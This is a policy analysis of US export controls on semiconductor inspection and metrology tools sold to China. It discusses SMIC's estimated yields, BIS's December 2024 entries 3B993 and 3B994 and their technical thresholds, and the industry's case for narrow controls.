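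Self-aligned patterning needs different measurements, and probably no fewer of them. Film thickness helps set the width and spacing of the finished lines, so a small error in deposition changes the dimensions of the circuit. STEEL Team and colleagues found metal lines with alternating widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, a typical sign of this method. The factory needs film and critical-dimension tools to keep such variation within limits. Overlay still matters because the factory needs further masks to cut the lines to length, and STEEL Team and colleagues list greater sensitivity to overlay among the drawbacks of SMIC's approach.

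Graphien's account of how a factory can reach 7 nm with older scanners is good evidence that measurement is part of China's route. Factories normally let a wafer move between several matched scanners, which is convenient but nearly doubles the overlay error. A factory can instead send a wafer back to the same scanner for the critical layers, and accept that production will stop if the machine breaks. It can also run its scanners more slowly, take more measurements and rework more wafers. All these steps are expensive, and the extra measurement and rework require more overlay tools. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), apparently the same engineer, wrote that Chinese factories had kept making advanced chips with the Western scanners they could still buy and with practices that most Western factories won't follow.

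If extra measurement makes up for weaker scanners, limiting overlay tools would close off one of the workarounds. This is an inference, and BIS did not make this argument in its 2023 rule.

### What is known about SMIC's yields

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced processes, so the available figures come from analysts, leaks and calculations. They disagree widely.

In September 2023, shortly after Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC's yield was good. Contacts in China had told them of a defect density of about 0.14 (presumably per square centimetre, the usual unit), and they put two of TSMC's processes at about half that. They also noted that the chip's layers looked clean in cross-section and that performance varied little between phones. They dismissed claims of a 10% yield as nonsense, but conceded that none of their evidence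 was conclusive.

A later estimate for the same period was worse. In mid-2025, LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quoted Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen. Sankar's supply-chain checks suggested that the 7 nm yield had been below 40% at launch and had since risen to between 60% and 70%. The pilot-line yield for SMIC's next process, which Sankar called 5.5 nm, was below 20%.

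Patel and colleagues gave only a defect density, and TD Cowen gave only yields. To make these figures comparable, the table uses the Poisson formula to calculate the remaining numbers. It assumes that TD Cowen's yields refer to a phone chip of 137 mm², the size that Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives for Huawei's Kirin 9020.

| Estimate | Process | Yield of the phone chip | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 6 cm² chip |
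| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | 7 nm | 83% | 0.14 | 43% |
| TD Cowen, for late 2023 | 7 nm | Under 40% | Over 0.67 | Under 2% |
| TD Cowen, mid-2025 | 7 nm | 60–70% | 0.26–0.37 | 11–21% |
| TD Cowen, mid-2025 | 5.5 nm pilot line | Under 20% | Over 1.17 | Under 0.1% |

The first two rows describe the same process in the same half-year, but their defect densities differ almost fivefold. Part of the gap may come from chips that have no defect but run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues called this loss of parametric yield the more important unknown. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) were less confident in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* than the firm had been a year earlier, and they reported rumours of poor parametric yields, especially on large chips.

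LaPedus also quotes yields calculated by Sam Wang, an independent consultant, for three Huawei chips: a phone processor, a medium AI chip and a large one. They range from 46% down to 25% for a 7 nm-class process and from 36% down to 15% for a 5 nm-class one. Wang's yield for the phone chip is lower than TD Cowen's, but the one for the large AI chip is higher than expected from the table, perhaps because Wang allowed for clustered defects or for chips that can run with some parts switched off.

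TD Cowen's estimate of 60–70% is probably the most useful figure for 7 nm yield because it is fairly recent and comes from a named analyst, though it is only one analyst's estimate. A few months earlier, Lee and Li put SMIC's yield at a third of TSMC's in *SiCarrier bets on DUV for 5nm chips*, which is hard to reconcile with 60–70% unless they meant larger or newer chips.

The evidence for the 5 nm class is weaker. A press report reposted on SemiWiki, an industry forum, gave an expected yield of about 30%. Wccftech covered a rumour of 60–70%, which another leaker believed was made up. SMIC has since begun producing Huawei's Kirin 9030 on the process, which it calls N+3. Sources disagree on whether N+3 belongs to the 5 nm class. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* describes it as much less dense than commercial 5 nm processes, and STEEL Team and colleagues call it a third-generation 7 nm process.

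To produce the Kirin 9030, SMIC must have either improved on its pilot line's yield or accepted a very low one. Teardowns can't show which, because they examine only chips that worked. STEEL Team and colleagues judged SMIC's N+3 process less mature than TSMC's comparable process but gave no yield figure. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges", mainly because SMIC prints fine metal lines with DUV multipatterning.

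### How much of the shortfall comes from missing tools

Missing inspection tools can't explain much of SMIC's low yield in 2023, because SMIC was missing few of them. Patel and colleagues wrote that year that SMIC had effectively the same equipment TSMC and Intel had used for their 7 nm processes. Toolmakers including KLA could sell SMIC nearly everything they made, since a metrology tool that works at 7 nm could plausibly be used in a 28 nm factory too. Before October 2022, SMIC had also used American tools from factories in Southeast Asia for work below 10 nm, according to *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, from the Danish research institute DIIS. Fuller reports another wave of foreign equipment purchases in 2023. Even SMIC's N+3 process runs on equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, according to Tom's Hardware.

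The lack of EUV can't fully explain the very low yields at 7 nm, although it is a more obvious cause and the one Chinese industry experts gave the DIIS researcher. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC built up its own first 7 nm process on the same generation of DUV scanners, and reached more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yields. The difference must be partly due to something else, such as experience, production volume or the condition of the machines.

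The loss of servicing is a plausible cause of yield problems at Chinese chipmakers. After the October 2022 rules, KLA, Applied Materials and Lam Research pulled their American staff out of SMIC and other advanced Chinese chipmakers, American Affairs reports. In 2025 SMIC reported a loss of yield that lasted more than a month. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* describes two causes, an accident during annual maintenance and faults that SMIC found while testing newly installed machines. Neither was a shortage of inspection tools, but the article suggests that the US ban on servicing advanced tools made such accidents more likely.

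SMIC's yield also seems to have risen under the controls. If TD Cowen is right, SMIC's 7 nm defect density fell by about half, or possibly much more, in less than two years. This looks slow compared with the illustrative rates above, since halving every six months would have cut defect density roughly tenfold in 20 months. But the estimate is too rough to show whether SMIC improved more slowly than it would have with unrestricted access to tools.

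McGuire sees the improvement as a reason to tighten controls. SMIC's most advanced factory had lost access to American technology, but Dutch and Japanese companies kept supplying and maintaining equipment there, which McGuire says helped it improve yields. A sceptic could reply that the factory improved without new KLA tools. The improvement doesn't clearly support either view, because SMIC kept the KLA tools it already had, and BIS first listed many inspection and metrology tools in December 2024, only about half a year before TD Cowen's estimate.

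The argument is therefore a weak explanation of SMIC's past yields, but it is stronger as a forecast for new factories and processes, where learning starts again and the factory needs more tools. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. Hua Hong's factories will need their own inspection tools. They also expect SMIC's next process to be harder than the last, with quadruple patterning on more layers and less margin for error.

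### Can the state pay for low yield?

China's government can pay for wasted wafers, and the cost may be modest. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that making 5 nm chips without EUV would add 55–60% to the cost of lithography. Lithography is about 30% of the total cost, so the whole process would cost about 20% more, before counting any loss of yield. A year later, they wrote that China's advanced logic factories would not be viable without subsidies, but that the subsidies were tiny compared with what the state had given to electric cars, steel and solar panels.

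Low yield hasn't made SMIC unprofitable either. Its net profit nearly tripled to $479 million in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of more than $3 billion (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue rose again to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to the state-owned Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). These results cover the whole company, which earns much of its money from older chips, so they don't show that the advanced lines make a profit.

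A better argument for tighter controls is that money can't easily replace the lost chips. At a 5% yield, a factory has to process eleven wafers to get as many working chips as one wafer provides at 55%. The state can pay for the extra wafers, but they also take up time on scanners and other machines that China can't freely buy. TD Cowen put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month in 2025, of which Huawei took about 15,000. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reported that by July 2026 this capacity was a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. When a factory can't process more wafers, it can still increase output by improving its yield.

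Designers can recover some of the yield lost to defects without better inspection. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 had two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 mm² each, and its 2026 successor has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. At a defect density that gives a yield of 70% on a phone chip, the Poisson formula gives 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller one. The change would therefore roughly double the area of working silicon from each wafer, although each finished chip contains less silicon.

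Memory supply also limits Huawei's output of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and names the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory next to the processor, as the main bottleneck. While that lasts, a higher yield of processors would add fewer finished AI chips than the formulas suggest. By 2028, Epoch AI expects memory to constrain Huawei less and the weakness of its individual chips to matter more. Larger dies are one of Huawei's few ways to address that weakness. To make 665 mm² dies at the yield it now gets on 400 mm² ones, SMIC would have to cut its defect density by 40%.

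## The case for narrow controls: the same tools serve old and new chips

Better inspection tools may help SMIC make more AI chips, but they also help factories that make chips for cars and household appliances, which BIS did not set out to restrict. Supporters of narrow controls argue that requiring a licence for every buyer in China would cost American toolmakers sales to these factories and add little at the advanced ones, where the end-use control already requires a licence.

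BIS adopted much of this argument in December 2024, when it listed a range of wafer inspection and metrology tools. But a year earlier it had required countrywide licences for several other kinds of tool that also serve old and new chips, so this overlap can't fully explain why inspection tools stayed off the list.

### Why one tool can serve several generations of chips

A deposition tool adds material to the wafer. If a toolmaker designs it to put one material into one kind of narrow hole, a factory whose chips lack such holes has little use for it. In December 2024, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security added an export control entry for tools that deposit an insulator in holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide. The Bureau associates holes of that shape with three-dimensional DRAM, a design for computers' main working memory. A factory that makes 28 nm microcontrollers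 would have no reason to buy such a tool.

Inspection and metrology tools examine a wafer without adding anything to it. The physics of measuring a film is the same for a 28 nm chip as for a 7 nm one, so engineers can switch between them by loading a different model of the film and a different set of acceptable values. A 28 nm factory and a 7 nm factory can also use the same patterned wafer inspection tool, because engineers can change the pixel size, the lighting and how much two neighbouring chips must differ before the tool flags a spot. The 28 nm factory might choose coarse pixels and a fast scan, while the 7 nm factory might accept a slower scan to catch smaller defects.

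The label "7 nm" also describes only a chip's most demanding layers. The upper wiring layers of an advanced chip are much coarser than the lowest ones, so a factory can check the upper layers with less sensitive tools. A factory that makes older chips for car brakes may want a more sensitive tool than its line widths suggest, because a faulty part could be dangerous. The tool a factory orders is therefore weak evidence of which chips it makes.

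But a tool sold for 28 nm, such as KLA's Puma 9650, may miss the defects that matter at 7 nm, even though a tool that is good enough for 7 nm will usually work at 28 nm. Older factories can use the best tools, but they don't necessarily need them, and some could make do with a less sensitive model.

Some of KLA's products are specialised. KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022) reported that revenue from patterning systems had risen 67% in a year, partly because of strong growth in EUV mask inspection for chips at 5 nm and below. A year later BIS required a licence for any sale of EUV mask inspection tools to China but added no controls on wafer inspection tools. One would expect this if BIS was sorting tools by whether older factories could use them.

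### The principle BIS stated in December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its new entries for wafer inspection and metrology in two groups, 3B993 and 3B994. BIS said the tools in 3B993 enable the production of advanced-node chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones, and therefore "do not warrant nationwide license requirements or a presumption of denial". It gave the same reason for 3B994, which covers tools that can "support" advanced production. It kept 3B001 for tools used only for advanced chips or designed specifically for them.

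BIS chose the lighter treatment, which did not require a licence for every Chinese buyer, even though it considered the tools important. It described the ability to detect very small defects as critical for advanced production and said that accurate overlay matters for multipatterning. These are two of the main points in the case for tighter controls.

Even under the lighter treatment, advanced factories and companies on the Entity List still needed a licence. The same rule created an exemption that lets certain restricted factories buy equipment for older chips, as long as they aren't currently making advanced ones. BIS left every tool in 3B993 and 3B994 out of that exemption, so these factories can't use it to buy those tools, even for making older chips.

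### The industry's case

Two trade groups made most of the public arguments used here. SEMI represents companies across the electronics supply chain, including equipment makers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) says its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue. Both wrote about chips and chipmaking equipment in general, but some of their arguments apply especially strongly to tools that every factory uses.

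In November 2020, before the China-wide controls, SEMI told BIS that most chipmaking equipment was widely available outside the United States. It argued that US-only controls would therefore do little to stop the technology from spreading and would hurt American companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association later called everything affected by the October 2022 rule "widely available commercial items", and added that most of it had been on sale in China for years. Those sales do not show that foreign companies could replace American suppliers, because a tool can be sold in China for years and still come only from American companies.

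Losing sales in China could leave American companies with less money for research. China bought 35% of the chips that American companies sold in 2022 and was the largest market for chipmaking equipment (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024). In March 2025 the association estimated that companies spend about 20% of revenue on research and development (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). At that rate, a billion dollars of lost sales would mean about $200 million less for research, and a foreign competitor that won those sales could spend more on its own research. This estimate is rough because a company can cut other spending first and an industry-wide average may not fit a toolmaker such as KLA. But the Commerce Department acknowledged in December 2023 that export controls may reduce research funding.

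If only advanced factories want a tool, toolmakers lose few additional sales under a countrywide control, because the end-use control already blocks most sales to those factories. A countrywide control on a tool that every factory wants also puts sales to older factories at risk.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also argued that broad controls give Chinese toolmakers a market. When controls cover only the most advanced tools, a Chinese company has to invest heavily to reach a few customers, and the technology keeps advancing while it tries to catch up. When controls also cover ordinary tools, the company can sell to many more factories and use the income to develop better products. The association cited an analysis in which Chinese suppliers won 47% of machinery tenders from Chinese chip factories between January and August 2023.

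The mechanism is plausible, but the 47% share does not show that the controls caused it. The association gave no earlier share for comparison, and China's government was already paying and pressing its companies to build a domestic industry. Wafer inspection tools were also largely free of countrywide controls in those months.

A company can lose sales because of a licence requirement even if BIS approves its application. The Semiconductor Industry Association said that many companies had waited years for a decision, while their foreign competitors needed no US licence. In its 2023 comments, it added that some foreign companies avoid American parts and technology even where no control applies, because they can't be sure what the rules cover or will cover next. If every 28 nm factory in China needed a licence for a KLA tool, some would probably buy elsewhere to avoid the wait.

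The industry was less consistent about what BIS should do instead. In 2020 SEMI said BIS should not restrict a technology when it could restrict particular uses or buyers. By January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association was calling the end-use controls "arguably unnecessary" because BIS had already listed the most advanced equipment. In October 2025, after BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) again urged it to avoid unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage.

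This inconsistency matters for inspection tools because, in January 2024, the end-use control was the main thing stopping KLA from selling them to advanced factories that were not on the Entity List. The case for leaving a generic tool off the control list depends on a working end-use control, because without one the tool would be available to factories making advanced chips as well as those making older ones.

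The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint about allied governments can also support a longer list of controlled equipment. The association wrote that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed with the United States on a set of equipment to control, but had not adopted anything equivalent to the US end-use controls. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore sell unlisted tools even to advanced Chinese factories. The association concluded that the US end-use controls were unfair and ineffective. But the governments could also have closed this gap by adding the better inspection tools to the shared list, which would have restricted KLA's competitors as well.

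### What the Export Control Reform Act tells BIS to weigh

BIS takes most of its authority over these exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In their comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other companies relied on four of its provisions:

- The United States should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on its economy.
- The government must keep evaluating how the controls affect American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and avoid harming it.
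- Unilateral controls on goods that are widely available abroad are generally less effective.
- The president must seek the cooperation of other governments in imposing consistent controls.

But the Act also makes it US policy to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security. The provisions that companies cited set no standard for how much economic harm a given gain in security justifies. Companies also objected that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should have secured allied support first. BIS replied that the Act allows it to act before reaching a formal agreement when national security requires it, and that it was still seeking one.

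Industry also objected to the procedure BIS used. A separate part of the Act covers "emerging and foundational technologies" and requires a period of public comment. SEMI's 2020 submission was about that part, and in August 2020 BIS had named chipmaking equipment as a possible foundational technology. But BIS did not use that part of the Act for the October 2022 rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had skipped the process while imposing the kind of control it was meant for.

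None of the four provisions mentions tools that serve both old and new chips. The principle BIS stated in 2024 fits best with the duty to consider the economy, because restricting a generic tool puts more ordinary sales at risk than restricting a specialized one, though this link is an inference. The Act gives BIS good grounds for a light control on inspection tools but does not seem to require one.

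### Seven other generic tools

Factories also etch, clean and heat wafers to make chips of every generation, and they print both old and new chips with DUV scanners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nevertheless put some of the tools for these steps under countrywide control in October 2023. In December 2024, BIS moved seven items from export classification 3B001 to 3B993, citing their "node-agnostic nature" and their established use in making older chips.

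| Item moved to the lighter entry | What the tool does | Closest tools still under countrywide control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-aspect-ratio etch | Cuts deep, narrow features | Etch tools that remove silicon-germanium and spare silicon |
| Radical-assisted deposition | Deposits an insulator using reactive particles made away from the wafer | A version for smaller, more tightly spaced features |
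| Batch deposition | Coats a stack of wafers with films containing silicon and carbon | Other deposition tools, but not this type |
| Less advanced DUV scanners | Print circuit patterns | More advanced DUV scanners |
| Annealing | Heats copper, cobalt or tungsten so that it flows into gaps | None |
| Cleaning before copper deposition | Removes polymer residue and copper oxide | Single-wafer cleaning tools that dry with carbon dioxide |
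| Dry cleaning | Removes oxide from a surface | Single-wafer cleaning tools that dry with carbon dioxide |

Companies had to comply with the new arrangement from 31 December 2024, more than 13 months after the 2023 entries took effect. Throughout that time, a supplier needed a licence to sell a listed annealing tool to a Chinese factory that made only older chips, but not to sell it KLA's best wafer inspection tool.

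In 2023, BIS claimed that nearly all the newly listed equipment was useful only for advanced logic chips. That was fairly accurate for deposition, where BIS later moved two of the sixteen entries, but less accurate for annealing, where it moved both entries. BIS did not say in 2024 that its earlier claim had been wrong, but the reason it gave for moving the entries is hard to reconcile with that claim.

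BIS also showed that it can divide a single type of tool between the two levels of control. It did so for several machines in December 2024:

- **Nanoimprint lithography**, which stamps a pattern onto the wafer: a tool falls under countrywide control if its overlay is better than 1.5 nm, and in the lighter entry if it is between 1.5 and 4 nm.
- **Directional etch with fast gas valves:** the lighter entry relaxes the limits of the 2023 one, from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the valves and from 20 to 10 temperature elements in the wafer holder.
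- **Insulator deposition for DRAM:** the countrywide entry starts at features 200 times as deep as they are wide, and the lighter one at 50 times.

BIS could have split wafer inspection tools in the same way, with the most sensitive in 3B001 and the rest in 3B993, but it put them all in the groups with lighter controls. It does not seem to have applied its principle strictly. Even the most sensitive inspection tool remains useful for older chips, which could justify the lighter controls, but an etch tool with 20 temperature elements can presumably etch older chips too.

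Whether a tool is generic therefore explains only part of the difference in treatment. It explains why BIS controlled EUV mask inspection but not wafer inspection in 2023, and why it put only the light control on wafer inspection from December 2024. But BIS also used the heavier control for generic annealing tools and scanners in 2023 while adding no control for generic inspection tools, and that difference must have another explanation.

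### Why BIS listed inspection tools so late

In its statement about legitimate uses, BIS gave a reason for how it treated inspection tools once it listed them, but it did not say why it had waited until December 2024 to list them. The table lists four possible reasons for the delay, all inferred from documented facts.

| Possible reason | Documented fact behind it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
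| BIS thought the end-use control was enough | In 2023 BIS told companies that tools in the old inspection entry, 3B992, needed a licence for China only for restricted end uses | The end-use control also covered etch tools, and BIS listed those anyway |
| BIS listed only what its allies would control too | The Semiconductor Industry Association says that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed on a specific list | The 2022 list was unilateral and also left out inspection tools |
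| A threshold was hard to write | BIS defined many deposition tools by the structures they make, and inspection tools make none | The old entry already had a threshold based on defect size |
| Industry opposed it | Trade groups objected to unilateral controls, and BIS changed some deposition entries after comments | The 2022 list had no inspection tools for the comments to remove, and the same groups opposed controls on other equipment |

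The end-use control is the most convincing of these explanations for the first two years, particularly together with the tools' wide use. BIS knew that it covered inspection tools bound for advanced factories, and a countrywide licence requirement would mainly have extended controls to sales to older factories. This doesn't explain why BIS treated etch and annealing tools differently.

It also doesn't explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted in December 2024. The most likely trigger was that Chinese companies of concern, as BIS reported, had kept buying tools made abroad with American technology or components. BIS wrote new foreign direct product rules in response. These rules use list entries to define which tools they cover, and for certain sales by companies from exempted allied countries, they cover only tools in 3B993. In those cases the rules would not have covered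 an inspection tool that stayed in the old entry, 3B992, so BIS needed a new entry to include it. BIS documented the purchases and the design of the rules, but it is an inference that these led it to list inspection tools.

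## Whether a technical threshold can single out advanced tools

In December 2024 BIS wrote several technical thresholds for inspection tools, in entries 3B993 and 3B994. It may have left these tools off its lists before then because a threshold was hard to write. The thresholds exclude most old tools, but a tool that meets them may be useful to both a 7 nm factory and a 28 nm one. Some of the limits also depend on settings or software that can change after a sale. These flaws have mattered little for American sales so far, because the licence requirement depends mainly on the buyer. They would matter much more if the United States used the same entries to control sales to a whole country.

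### Patterned wafer inspection: the 21 nm limit

Entry 3B993.q.1 covers equipment that inspects patterned wafers for defects or measures those defects. A tool has to meet all three of these conditions:

- It is designed or modified for wafers at least 300 mm across.
- It is designed or modified to detect defects of 21 nm or smaller.
- It has a light source with a wavelength below 400 nm, an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nm or finer, a cold field emission electron source, or at least two electron-beam sources.

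Wafer size is the simplest condition. Factories make advanced-node chips on 300 mm wafers, while many plants for older chips still use 200 mm ones. But 28 nm factories also use 300 mm wafers, so this condition excludes only tools for the oldest plants.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the 21 nm limit briefly, saying it believed detecting such defects was "critical for advanced-node production". Circuit dimensions suggest why. If metal lines repeat every 42 nm and the lines and gaps are equally wide, each gap is 21 nm, and a particle of that size can bridge it. In SMIC's newest process the lines repeat every 32.5 nm, which leaves gaps of about 16 nm.

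The first 16 and 14 nm logic chips were coarser, with lines repeating about every 50 to 65 nm and gaps of 25 nm or more. An inspection tool that can detect particles down to 25 nm could find a gap-sized particle on many of those chips, but the entry doesn't cover it. The entry's threshold therefore seems to fit 7 nm chips better than 16/14 nm ones, although BIS's own definition of advanced-node logic starts at 16/14 nm. The mismatch is probably smaller in practice, because a particle narrower than the gap can also ruin a chip and factories want some margin.

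Small defects are hard to find with light because they scatter so little of it. For a particle much smaller than the wavelength, the scattered power follows Rayleigh's law:

scattered power ∝ d⁶ / λ⁴

Here d is the particle's diameter and λ is the wavelength. The light's electric field pushes the charges in the particle back and forth, so the particle acts as a tiny antenna. The antenna's strength is proportional to the particle's volume, and so to d³, and the power it radiates is proportional to the square of that strength, or d⁶. An antenna of a given strength also radiates more power at shorter wavelengths, which accounts for the λ⁴.

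Some examples show how steep this is:

- A 21 nm particle scatters 64 times less light than a 42 nm one.
- It scatters 2.85 times less than a 25 nm one.
- Halving the wavelength from 532 to 266 nm, two common laser wavelengths, raises the scattered power 16 times.

A toolmaker could make up for the drop from 25 to 21 nm by switching from 400 nm light to about 308 nm. It could also use a brighter source, a better detector or a slower scan.

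For patterned wafers, the sixth-power law is only a guide, because the circuits also scatter light and many defects are missing or extra bits of pattern, not round particles. Some tools combine the scattered light with light reflected from the wafer, and their signal can fall with the third power of defect size instead of the sixth. Smaller defects are still harder to see in every case, and shorter wavelengths usually help.

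The 400 nm condition is set roughly at the border between visible and ultraviolet light. Some inspectors use a broadband plasma lamp, which produces many wavelengths, and BIS said such a tool meets the condition if it can be tuned both above and below 400 nm. Japan later adopted the same limit. In its slides on the change, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) specified that "light source" includes crystals of caesium lithium borate made to convert laser light to another wavelength. Toolmakers use such crystals to produce deep ultraviolet light. An optical tool that finds 21 nm defects will almost certainly use ultraviolet light anyway, so the wavelength condition probably excludes very few tools that meet the size limit.

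An electron beam about a nanometre wide can easily show a 21 nm defect, so the size limit excludes few electron-beam tools. The control is narrow mainly because of its conditions on the electron source. A cold field emission source uses a strong electric field to pull electrons from a sharp, unheated tip. The electrons leave with nearly the same energy, so a lens can focus them to a smaller spot. Extra sources let a tool cover more of the wafer in the same time. BIS did not explain why it chose 1.65 nm.

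### Wafer shape and overlay: measuring before and after printing

Entry 3B993.q.2 has two parts. Paragraph q.2.a covers stand-alone tools that measure the shape of a wafer before printing and use the result to improve the overlay or focus of an advanced scanner. A bent wafer distorts slightly when the scanner clamps it flat, and the measurements help correct the resulting error. The entry leaves out shape sensors built into the scanner.

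The scanner has to be an EUV machine, or an immersion DUV machine with a numerical aperture above 1.3. Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but water between the lens and the wafer raises that limit. BIS calculates the smallest feature a scanner can print as a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which gives about 37 nm for 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.3. The condition excludes dry scanners and the earliest immersion machines, but not 28 nm factories, which use the same immersion scanners as 7 nm ones.

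Paragraph q.2.b covers tools that measure overlay or focus on product wafers after the resist has been developed or after etching. The tool must work by comparing images or analysing diffracted light, and it must measure overlay to an accuracy of 0.5 nm or better. It must also be designed for integration into a track or have fast wavelength switching.

Half a nanometre is small compared with the errors that the tool measures. Suppose a scanner's overlay error is 2.4 nm, the limit that BIS uses to identify advanced DUV scanners. If the scanner's error and the measurement error are random and independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

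- With a measurement error of 0.5 nm, the total is √(2.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.45 nm, or 2% more than the true figure.
- With a measurement error of 1.5 nm, it is √(2.4² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.83 nm, or 18% more.

A constant measurement error does more harm than a random one, because engineers will shift the next wafers to correct an offset that isn't there.

A track is the machine that coats wafers with photoresist and develops it after exposure. An overlay tool inside the track can measure wafers as they come out, without moving them to another machine, so the factory can check more wafers while they can still be reworked.

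Fast wavelength switching speeds up the detection of errors in overlay measurements, which factories take on small marks that have one part in each layer. If etching or polishing leaves a mark's edges lopsided, the measured offset changes with the colour of the light, so measuring at several wavelengths helps to reveal the error. The entry defines "fast" as changing the wavelength and taking a measurement in less than 25 milliseconds. A tool that measures 500 marks at five wavelengths takes 2,500 measurements per wafer, which requires about a minute at 25 milliseconds each and more than four minutes at 100.

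In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that a machine "must have" fast wavelength switching to meet q.2.b, but the entry itself requires either fast switching or the ability to fit into a track. An accurate tool that fits into a track but switches slowly therefore meets the entry, although it would not meet the preamble's description. Exporters should follow the entry because it is the legal text. METI also made the two features alternatives in Japan's version, which suggests that the mistake is in the preamble.

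### Film and critical-dimension tools: a test based on software

Entry 3B994.q.3 contains no performance limit. It covers optical tools for measuring thin films or critical dimensions if they are designed for 300 mm wafers and contain "software designed for measuring non-planar transistors".

Testing the software makes sense because these tools measure by fitting reflected light to a model. For a flat film, the software may only need to find the thickness and a few optical properties. A fin-shaped transistor also has a height, a width, a wall angle and films on its sides, and different combinations of these can produce similar reflections. The software needs a three-dimensional model to distinguish them. A factory making flat transistors can use the same lamp, lens and detector without that model.

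Of the three entries, this one most closely matches BIS's definition of advanced-node logic, since the definition covers all logic chips with non-planar transistors. A general note to 3B994 limits it to equipment for volume production, such as machines that accept a standard wafer carrier, so it does not cover laboratory instruments.

The word "optical" also excludes KLA's X-ray tool for deep holes in memory chips and the electron microscopes that Hitachi High-Tech sells for measuring critical dimensions. A microscope that measures line width would normally stay in the old anti-terrorism entry, 3B992, unless it also inspects for defects in a way that meets 3B993.q.1.

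### Seven tools and the entries that cover them

The tools in this table are made up, but each has a plausible set of features.

| Tool | New entry | Deciding feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optical inspector for patterned 300 mm wafers, finds 20 nm defects with 266 nm light | 3B993.q.1 | Meets all three conditions |
| The same inspector with a 25 nm limit | None | Defect size |
| A 20 nm inspector for 200 mm wafers only | None | Wafer size |
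| Unpatterned wafer inspector that finds 15 nm particles | None | Entry covers only patterned wafers |
| Stand-alone overlay tool, accurate to 0.3 nm, 30 milliseconds per wavelength | None | Switching speed |
| Film tool for 300 mm wafers with software for non-planar transistors | 3B994.q.3 | Software |
| The same film tool without that software | None | Software |

The oddest result is that no new entry covers the unpatterned wafer inspector, although it finds smaller particles than the 20 nm inspector. That difference is normal because a blank wafer has no circuits to scatter light. Advanced factories need unpatterned wafer inspectors too, and BIS gave no reason for leaving them out. BIS also left most DUV mask inspection tools in the old entry 3B991, although multipatterning increases the number of masks a factory has to inspect.

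Real products are harder to classify from public information. KLA's 3935 and 3920 EP, two broadband plasma inspectors for patterned wafers, very likely meet 3B993.q.1. The Puma 9650 is less clear because KLA describes it as a tool for chips at 28 nm and above, which refers to a generation of chips, not the size of the smallest defect the tool can find. KLA can classify the Puma from its own test data, but an outsider would have to guess.

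KLA's film tool for 2 nm logic chips almost certainly falls under 3B994.q.3 if it is designed for 300 mm wafers, because chips of that generation have non-planar transistors and the tool must be able to model them. KLA's tool for mapping wafer shape probably meets 3B993.q.2.a, since KLA says a factory can send the tool's data to the scanner.

ASML's eScan 1100 has 25 electron beams, but the entry refers to the number of sources, and a toolmaker can split the electrons from one source into many beams. In its note on the Japanese entry, METI adds only that two or more electron-beam sources must be present. A machine with one source and 25 beams might be covered only if its resolution or type of source qualifies it.

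### What a listing changes

The new entries change little for a typical American sale, as the two factories from the Puma example show. Factory A makes 28 nm chips and is not on the Entity List, so a supplier can ship all seven tools there without a licence. Factory B makes 14 nm chips, so all seven tools need a licence under the end-use control, including the five that no new entry covers.

The licence requirement for 3B993 and 3B994 applies to companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses this mark for companies that support, or could support, China's production of advanced-node chips. It reviews each application under the policy it has set for that company. Of the ordinary licence exceptions, only a narrow one for the US government applies to shipments to China. But companies on the Entity List usually need a licence for any American tool, so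 this requirement mostly repeats an existing one.

A tool's classification can still change the outcome in some cases:

- **Restricted factories making older chips.** Under the December 2024 exemption, an eligible factory on the Entity List can receive the 25 nm inspector but not the 20 nm one. It also can't use exempted parts to install, repair or maintain a tool in 3B993 or 3B994. BIS made one company eligible when it created the exemption.
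- **Factories whose chips are unknown.** Only tools listed in group 3B need a licence for these factories, so the film tool with the software needs one. The same tool without the software may not, because no other entry names film metrology.
- **Chinese toolmakers.** The licence requirement for parts sent to Chinese toolmakers now covers makers of the better overlay tools, which no earlier entry named.
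- **Foreign-made tools.** The entry often determines whether US rules reach a tool made abroad.

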